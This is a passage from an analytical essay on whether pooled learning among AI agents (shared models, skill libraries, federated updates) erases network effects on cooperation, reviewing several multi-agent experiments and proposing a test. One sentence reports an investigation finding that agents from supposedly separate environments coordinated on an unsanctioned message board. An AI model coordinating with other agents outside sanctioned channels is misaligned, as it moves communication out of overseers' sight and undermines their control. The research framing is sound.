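3. The system ran the old and new versions on relevant tasks under the same conditions.
4. If the new version did better, all agents received it the next day.

Two versions of a skill compete only in the nightly test. Every agent then gets the winning version, so the agents again nearly share one policy. A library could instead keep several skills for the same situation, let agents retrieve different ones, and remove those that do badly. Strategies would then compete within the population, and the replacement graph would depend on which agents can retrieve which skills.

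Ma and colleagues argue that the skills in use can't get worse over time, because only improvements pass the test. This argument may fail when agents affect each other. For example, a new skill might tell an agent to refuse to do favors in the donation game. If the skill is tested on one agent while its partners keep cooperating, that agent saves c per partner and the skill passes. Once all agents have it, each loses b − c per partner. A test that measured the payoffs of everyone affected would reject the skill. The problem doesn't arise in SkillClaw's experiments, where agents for different users don't interact.

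*SkillOS* (2026) leaves open the similar problem of how to assign credit when a shared skill contributes to one agent's success and another's failure. In a social dilemma, refusing to help has this effect because it benefits the agent that refuses at the other's expense.

Agents can also share skills through a central server without pooling their raw data or all receiving the same skills. In *FederatedSkill* (2026), agents send a server proposals to add, edit or delete skills, and a language-model agent on the server decides how the libraries should change. The records behind the proposals stay local. *P-FedSkill* (2026) gives each participant a personal selection, because a skill that helps with one set of tasks may not help much with another.

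### Changes to weights and learning while running

Retraining changes an agent's weights, and the new behavior lasts until the next update. Agents can also learn while they run, from their instructions, the conversation so far, or files they open. What they learn this way is lost when the session ends unless it is saved to memory, and it affects later behavior only when an agent retrieves it. *SkillLens* (2026) cites surveys that describe skills as a way to extend agents without retraining.

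Two agents with identical weights can therefore treat their partners differently. If one has just seen a partner break a promise and the other has not, the first may refuse a request that the second accepts. They may still have the same strategy, since a single policy such as "help those who helped you" produces different actions in different places. But if one agent's memory contains an instruction to always refuse and the other's contains an instruction to always help, their strategies differ even though their weights are the same.

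So one system can have different learning graphs on different timescales. A company might retrain the common model every few hours, update a skill library each night, and let agents exchange notes with their teammates all day. Retraining gives every agent the same model, so no variants are left to compete, but competing strategies can still spread between teammates through the notes. If successful agents' notes spread more, and teammates are also interaction partners, cooperation could in principle benefit from the network until the next update removes the differences. The learning graph may also differ from the one developers designed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI evaluation organization METR, found that OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200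 agents used the board from supposedly separate environments, according to Greenblatt (2026).

| Procedure | Gathered | Passed on | Recipients | Replacement graph (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | All agents' actions and payoffs | One set of weights | All agents | None, because no strategies compete |
| Separate policies, shared experience | All agents' actions and payoffs | The records themselves | All agents, for training their own policies | None, because agents share evidence and not strategies |
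| Population-based training | Scores, weights and hyperparameters | A better member's weights and hyperparameters | Weaker members | Complete, if members copy weights |
| Federated averaging or exchange between neighbors | Local updates or policies | An average, or a neighbor's policy | All agents, or neighbors on the communication network | None for averaging; the communication network if agents adopt better policies |
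| Language-model agents with a common model, memory or skills | Interactions, notes or proposed skills | New weights, notes or skills | All agents, or those with access | None for one model or one common set of skills; otherwise depends on who can retrieve competing notes or skills |

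## Does pooled learning make AI agents well-mixed? The argument premise by premise

The claim that pooled learning leaves AI agents with no more help from their network than a well-mixed population would have rests on five premises:

1. A network helps unconditional cooperators only through assortment.
2. Assortment arises only if agents copy behavior locally.
3. Pooled learning spreads behavior without regard to where agents sit on the interaction graph.
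4. What spreads is a fixed behavior, and learning credits it with individual payoffs.
5. Nothing else about the agents adapts locally.

If all five premises hold, local interaction does not help cooperation. The agents might still cooperate, as half of them do in the snowdrift game with zero overlap, but they would cooperate just as much with random partners.

The premise about assortment is close to simple arithmetic. But the premise that nothing else adapts locally is often false, because many AI agents now keep their own memories.

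### Help through assortment

If all agents have the same number of partners in the donation game, every cooperator gives up the same total payoff, so the network can help cooperators only by giving them more cooperating partners than defectors have.

Hubs complicate this. Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and half of everybody's partners cooperate. A cooperator with 50 partners earns 75, while a defector with four earns 10. But a defector in the hub's place would earn 125, so hubs help cooperation only if cooperators occupy them more often than defectors do. Copying from everyone does not make that more likely.

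Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested what happens when the experimenter supplies assortment directly. They trained 50 agents, who played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, but apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a polluted water source, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many in one place.

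These agents learned on two timescales. Within 1,000-step episodes, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy. More slowly, population-based training copied policies and settings from agents with high returns. Some agents also had a reward network, a small neural network that changed their reward according to how well all the players were doing. Only population-based training could change this network, so an agent could evolve to find other agents' success rewarding and then quickly learn to act on that.

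Wang and colleagues either matched agents at random or ranked them by how cooperative they had recently been and let agents of similar rank play together. The total reward per group came out as follows:

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| By cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
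| By cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One for all five players | Very high | Very high |

Assortment did not help agents that had no reward network. These agents learned only from their own rewards, which probably taught them to stop cooperating faster than selection could favor cooperators. A network that produces assortment can therefore fail to help if the agents also learn selfishly between rounds of selection.

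In the last row, cooperation succeeded even though the policies were matched at random. This isn't a counterexample, because all five players in an episode had the same reward network. Copies of a reward network therefore always played with each other, which is perfect assortment.

### Other sources of assortment

Weak-selection results provide the main support for the premise that assortment requires local copying. Partners are no more alike than agents picked at random when agents keep their partners but copy from everyone, or when they copy no one.

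*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) links imitation to pooled learning by proving that a population of imitators can act like a single learner. The proof requires each agent to play one partner and then imitate another, drawn at random. It fails if agents imitate the partner they have just played, because the spread of a behavior then depends on how well it does against that partner's behavior rather than against the whole population. So a population resembles one central learner when agents play one partner and copy another, which is also when a network stops helping cooperation.

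According to the same paper, it is also enough for agents to imitate rarely and average their payoffs over many interactions. On a fixed interaction graph, though, that average would still cover only the same few partners.

The main objection is that copies of a strategy can end up interacting with each other even when agents don't learn locally. In the phenotype and set models, agents learn from anyone but also take over their role model's partners, and selection can favor cooperation. AI developers could produce the same effect unintentionally. Suppose a company runs hundreds of teams of five agents, and the members of each team mostly deal with each other. If it replaces its worst team with five copies of an agent from its best team, those copies will mostly deal with each other. A cooperative strategy then earns b − c in most encounters, even though the company chose it from the whole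 population.

This objection doesn't apply to most updates, because an assistant that receives new weights or notes normally keeps the same user and deals with the same agents as before. But the premise needs correcting, because assortment arises if agents copy locally or if copies stay together. Whether copies stay together depends on how a company deploys its agents, which a description of the training method may not include.

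Strong selection may also make local play helpful to agents who learn from everyone. Choi's model and Wu and Wang's simulations with synchronous updating both suggest that this sometimes happens, although in Wu and Wang's simulations it happens only when the cost of cooperation is very low.

### Partial and regional pooling

When all agents share one set of weights, what they learn doesn't depend on their position in the network. But many systems pool less than that, and in a large population a little local copying is enough for the network to help cooperation somewhat. If agents have four partners and do half their copying locally, the critical ratio is 8, compared with 4 when all copying is local.

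How agents are divided into pools can matter more than how large the pools are. Suppose 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges connect are divided into nine pools of 100, each running one policy. If the pools are square blocks, on average 90% of an agent's partners share its policy, compared with 11% if agents are assigned to pools at random.

Now suppose policies spread from group to group according to average payoff, and partners outside a group are equally likely to cooperate whichever policy the group runs. A cooperating group then earns more than a defecting one when b/c exceeds 1 divided by the share of an agent's partners who are in its own group. This critical ratio is about 1.1 for the blocks and 9.1 for the random groups, although both pool the experience of 100 agents.

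This advantage requires competition between groups. If each group trains its policy only on its members' own payoffs and the policy ignores past actions, every group learns to defect in the donation game, however the agents are divided into groups.

The ten groups of 90 in Weng and Lee's experiment had no regional borders or competition. For each amount of exploration (how often agents try actions that seem worse), Weng and Lee looked for the harshest payoffs at which cooperation stayed above a cutoff. More exploration steadily lowered this limit with one shared policy, but with ten policies the limit fell and then partly recovered. Weng and Lee conclude that less sharing makes cooperation more robust.

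But the cutoff was 55% cooperation for the single policy and 15% for the ten, because the ten policies cooperated much less to begin with. A cooperation rate of 20% would count as failure for the single policy and success for the ten. The comparison shows that the two systems respond differently to exploration, but it doesn't show that less pooling produces more cooperation.

Local exchange can also amount to pooling if it continues long enough. On a ring of 100 agents, a policy that moves one step per round can reach everyone in 50 rounds. If agents always adopt the better policy and exchange policies for 50 rounds before they play again, they will all run the same policy, even though each receives policies from only two neighbors.

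Benjamin and Abate found something similar when they compared central, networked and independent learners. In practice, their networked agents learned considerably faster than independent ones and often about as well as a central learner. They also coped better than both alternatives with failed updates and changes in population size. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* gives conditions under which networked agents outperform central ones, assuming that the networked agents all agree on one policy within the available rounds of communication. A sparse network then determines which policy they adopt, but neighbors end up no more alike than strangers, so there is no assortment.

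The range of communication can still matter. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* reports that a smaller range helped learning converge in one class of games. But the agents in that study all try to raise the population's average reward, so the result is about the speed of learning and does not show whether local sharing protects cooperators from defectors.

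### Individual and group credit

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of the whole argument in *MAPPO-LCR*. They placed 40,000 agents on a 200 by 200 grid, where the agents played a public goods game in overlapping groups of five. All agents ran the same policy, which took as input the agent's own last action, the number of cooperators in its group, and the cooperation rate in the whole population. Training credited each agent with its own payoff.

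Every agent belongs to five groups, so contributing to all of them changes its own payoff by r − 5, where r is the game's multiplier. In 50 runs for each multiplier, the shared policy always ended in defection when r was below 5 and in cooperation when r was above 5. When r was 5, an average of 42.5% of agents cooperated.

So the shared policy cooperated only once a contribution returned at least its own value to the contributor, the same condition under which cooperation succeeds in a large well-mixed population. When agents on the same grid imitated their neighbors instead, some cooperated from r = 3.7. At r = 4.4, about 76% of them cooperated, while all agents using the shared policy defected.

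The argument predicts this, but the comparison changes the whole learning method, not just the range of learning. Yang and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated to some extent even at low multipliers, but never reached 60% cooperation at r = 6, where contributing was better for the agent itself. The cooperation rate thus depends partly on how well an algorithm learns the game. Yang and colleagues also started the comparison with all cooperators in one half of the grid, which gives imitators a cluster from the start. A control in which the same agents played random partners would have shown how much of the cooperation came from the grid.

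Learning can also credit more than individual payoffs. Yang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.75 points for every cooperator in an agent's own group, including the agent itself, and full cooperation then appeared from r = 4.4. They describe the bonus as a signal about cooperation in the neighborhood, but an agent that cooperates raises its own bonus by 0.75 whatever its neighbors do. Contributing therefore increases an agent's own reward when r − 5 + 0.75 is positive, or when r is above 4.25. This is close to the observed threshold, so the direct reward for cooperating seems to explain most of the effect.

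Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method on the same game in *TUC-PPO*. The method gives cooperators a "team utility" that rises with the number of cooperating neighbors. With a multiplier (r) of 3.5, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbors gets a team utility of 1.1, while a defector with the same neighbors gets none. Cooperation became reliable from about r = 3.6, compared with above 5 for the standard method. The network affects the reward here only because the designers made cooperators' rewards depend on it.

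Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks come closer to real group credit, since selection was based on the whole group's return. However, the successful version both credited the group and gave all five players the same reward network, and either change could have helped. When all players have the same network, selecting on a randomly chosen player's own return would on average favor the same networks as selecting on the group's total.

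Pooled learners can cooperate under group credit, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their network helps them. For the network to help, credit must cover a team rather than the whole population, and an agent's partners must be more likely than random agents to be its teammates.

Individual payoffs may also have little effect on what spreads. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) gave groups of language-model agents a search task on eight communication networks. The agents' copying depended mostly on position rather than payoff. If agents copied this way in a social dilemma, cooperators could gain nothing from clustering, even on a network where agents copy only their partners.

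### Policies that respond to partners

Weng and Lee's agents shared a policy that could respond to what an agent's neighbors had just done. Cooperation stayed relatively high when payoffs were equivalent to b/c = 5 and agents explored little, even though training credited each agent with its own payoff.

Assortment can't explain this, since all agents had the same strategy. Reciprocity is more likely, because training gave later payoffs nearly full weight.

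Weng and Lee also changed the interaction graph while keeping the shared policy. Cooperation was nearly the same on a grid, a random graph and a modular graph, each with four neighbors per agent, at every level of exploration. These results contradict the abstract's claim that random networks eliminate cooperation. The arrangement of the links seems to matter little for this learner.

Local interaction may still help. Agents kept the same partners on all these graphs, so reciprocity could work on each. Only a version with new partners every round could show whether lasting partnerships were necessary.

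Cooperation was low at every level of exploration on a fourth graph, a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few are long. Weng and Lee suggest that the long links disrupted local coordination, but agents cooperated on a random graph, which has even more long links. Small-world networks usually give agents unequal numbers of neighbors, while the policy has exactly four inputs for neighbors' actions. The low cooperation might come from this mismatch rather than from the shape of the network.

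Cooperation can spread among language-model agents when neither graph has any structure. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents with the same underlying model play a version of the donation game for 12 rounds. The pairs were random, and no agent met the same partner twice. In each pair, one agent could give up any share of its resources, and the other received twice that amount.

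After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs. Because new agents learned from the top half of the whole population and everyone played random partners, network structure could not promote cooperation.

Cooperation rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents in those runs gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones.

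The agents could cooperate without structure because their strategies depended on reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. One tenth-generation Claude strategy began by donating 62% and gave less to agents that had recently been stingy. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one past round, cooperation rose less with Claude and no longer rose with Gemini.

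Selection may not be the whole explanation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and Vallinder and Hughes can't rule out that the model makes strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by adding a neutral condition without selection. If strategies change the same way in that condition, payoffs are not the cause.

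### Local memory and fine-tuning

The premise that nothing else adapts locally holds for agents that start every session with no memory of earlier ones and run the same policy until the next update. It fails once agents keep their own memories, and a network can then help cooperation even if all learning about strategy is global.

For example, suppose every agent runs the same kind of policy, learned from the whole population, and keeps notes on its partners from its last 20 encounters. An agent with four fixed partners meets each about five times in those 20 encounters, while an agent that meets random members of a large population hardly ever meets the same one twice. With five encounters per partner, selection can favor tit-for-tat over constant defection if b/c is above 1.5, even when agents copy from everyone. With one encounter per partner, tit-for-tat behaves the same as unconditional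 cooperation, and selection opposes it.

Here the interaction graph clearly helps cooperation. It helps through reciprocity, not assortment, so the benefit doesn't depend on how widely the agents copy.

A defender of the argument could reply that pooled updates erase local adaptation before it matters, but that depends on what the updates replace and how often. Replacing an agent's weights every few hours would quickly undo local fine-tuning, but it wouldn't necessarily delete the agent's notes about its partners. A policy that uses such notes well could even spread through the pooled updates.

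Shared notes, by contrast, could make the network unnecessary for cooperation. If all agents can read reliable records of how everyone has behaved, an agent can reward a cooperator it has never met, as the agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment did. Cooperation might then do as well with random partners as with fixed ones, and the population might cooperate more than before.

Local adaptation can also work against cooperation, as it probably did among Wang and colleagues' agents without reward networks.

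### What experiments have varied

No experiment on AI agents seems to have varied the interaction and learning graphs separately in a social dilemma, at least among preprints up to October 2026. Existing experiments change one graph, or change the learning method along with it:

| Experiment | Who plays with whom | Who learns from whom | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Random pairs | New agents, from the best half of the population | Resources |
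| Wang and colleagues | Groups matched at random or by cooperativeness | Weaker agents, from better ones anywhere | Group reward |
| Weng and Lee | Four kinds of fixed graph | All agents share one policy; on the grid, also ten policies | Cooperation |
| Yang and colleagues | One grid | All agents share one policy, or imitate neighbors | Cooperation |
| Son and colleagues | Many fixed graphs | Each agent, from its own games | Cooperation |
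| Benjamin and Abate | The whole population | Central, networked or independent learners | Speed of learning |

Vallinder and Hughes also describe a 2024 study by Nisioti and colleagues in which the right network structure made language-model agents more innovative in a video game. Like the search task on eight networks, the study is about how agents find good solutions, not whether they help others at their own expense.

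*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) studies cooperation among language-model agents on a lattice and on a network where agents have unequal numbers of neighbors. It mainly compares the agents' cooperation rates with those of human players, rather than comparing different ranges of learning. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) separates the network that determines payoffs from the one along which strategies spread, but only in a mathematical model.

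### A decisive experiment

A better test would keep the interaction graph and the learning method fixed and change only whom agents can copy. For example, 1,024 agents with small neural networks could play the donation game on a 32 by 32 grid, each with four partners. The network weights would spread along the replacement graph by death-birth updating.

Under weak selection, the pairwise comparison update rule doesn't favor cooperation here even when agents copy only their partners. Researchers who used this rule and found no benefit to cooperation under global learning could therefore wrongly attribute the result to pooling.

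The share of copying from the whole population could then range from none to all. With b/c = 10 and weak selection, the formula for partly pooled copying predicts that selection favors cooperation until this share reaches about 60%. Another version could compare pooling within square blocks to pooling within random groups of the same size, to separate the effect of the amount of pooling from the effect of its location.

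Every version needs a control in which agents copy in the same way but play four new random partners each round. The difference in cooperation between the fixed-partner version and this control shows how much local interaction helps. Without the control, one can't tell whether the network helps or the agents would cooperate anyway.

Agents in the basic version should have no memory of their partners and should not train between copying events. Adding one of these at a time would test the premises about fixed behavior and local adaptation. The predictions are:

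| Who supplies new weights | Help from fixed partners, without memory | Help from fixed partners, with memory of each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partners only | Yes, through assortment | Yes, through assortment and possibly reciprocity |
| Partners and strangers | Less as the share of strangers grows | Possibly, through both |
| Everyone equally | None under weak selection | Possibly, through reciprocity |

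The experiment would also have to measure assortment, which cannot be inferred from cooperative actions alone once agents have memory. A tit-for-tat player cooperates with another tit-for-tat player but soon defects against a constant defector, so partners' actions can match even when their strategies differ. To compare strategies, the experimenter could test a copy of every agent on the same invented histories and check whether partners respond more alike than random pairs do.

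If fixed partners increase cooperation but assortment is zero, the increase must come from something other than assortment, such as reciprocity. If assortment remains when agents copy from everyone, the likely cause is strong selection or the placement of copies. If agents cooperate equally with fixed and random partners, the network does not increase cooperation, even if the level of cooperation is high.

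Small neural networks are a more practical place to start than language-model agents, which would cost more and need an additional neutral condition where they read randomly chosen strategies instead of successful ones. One of Vallinder and Hughes's runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $10.21 for about 1,400 decisions. At that price, a run with 100 agents, each deciding separately about four partners for ten rounds in each of 50 generations, would cost about $1,400, and every condition would need many runs.
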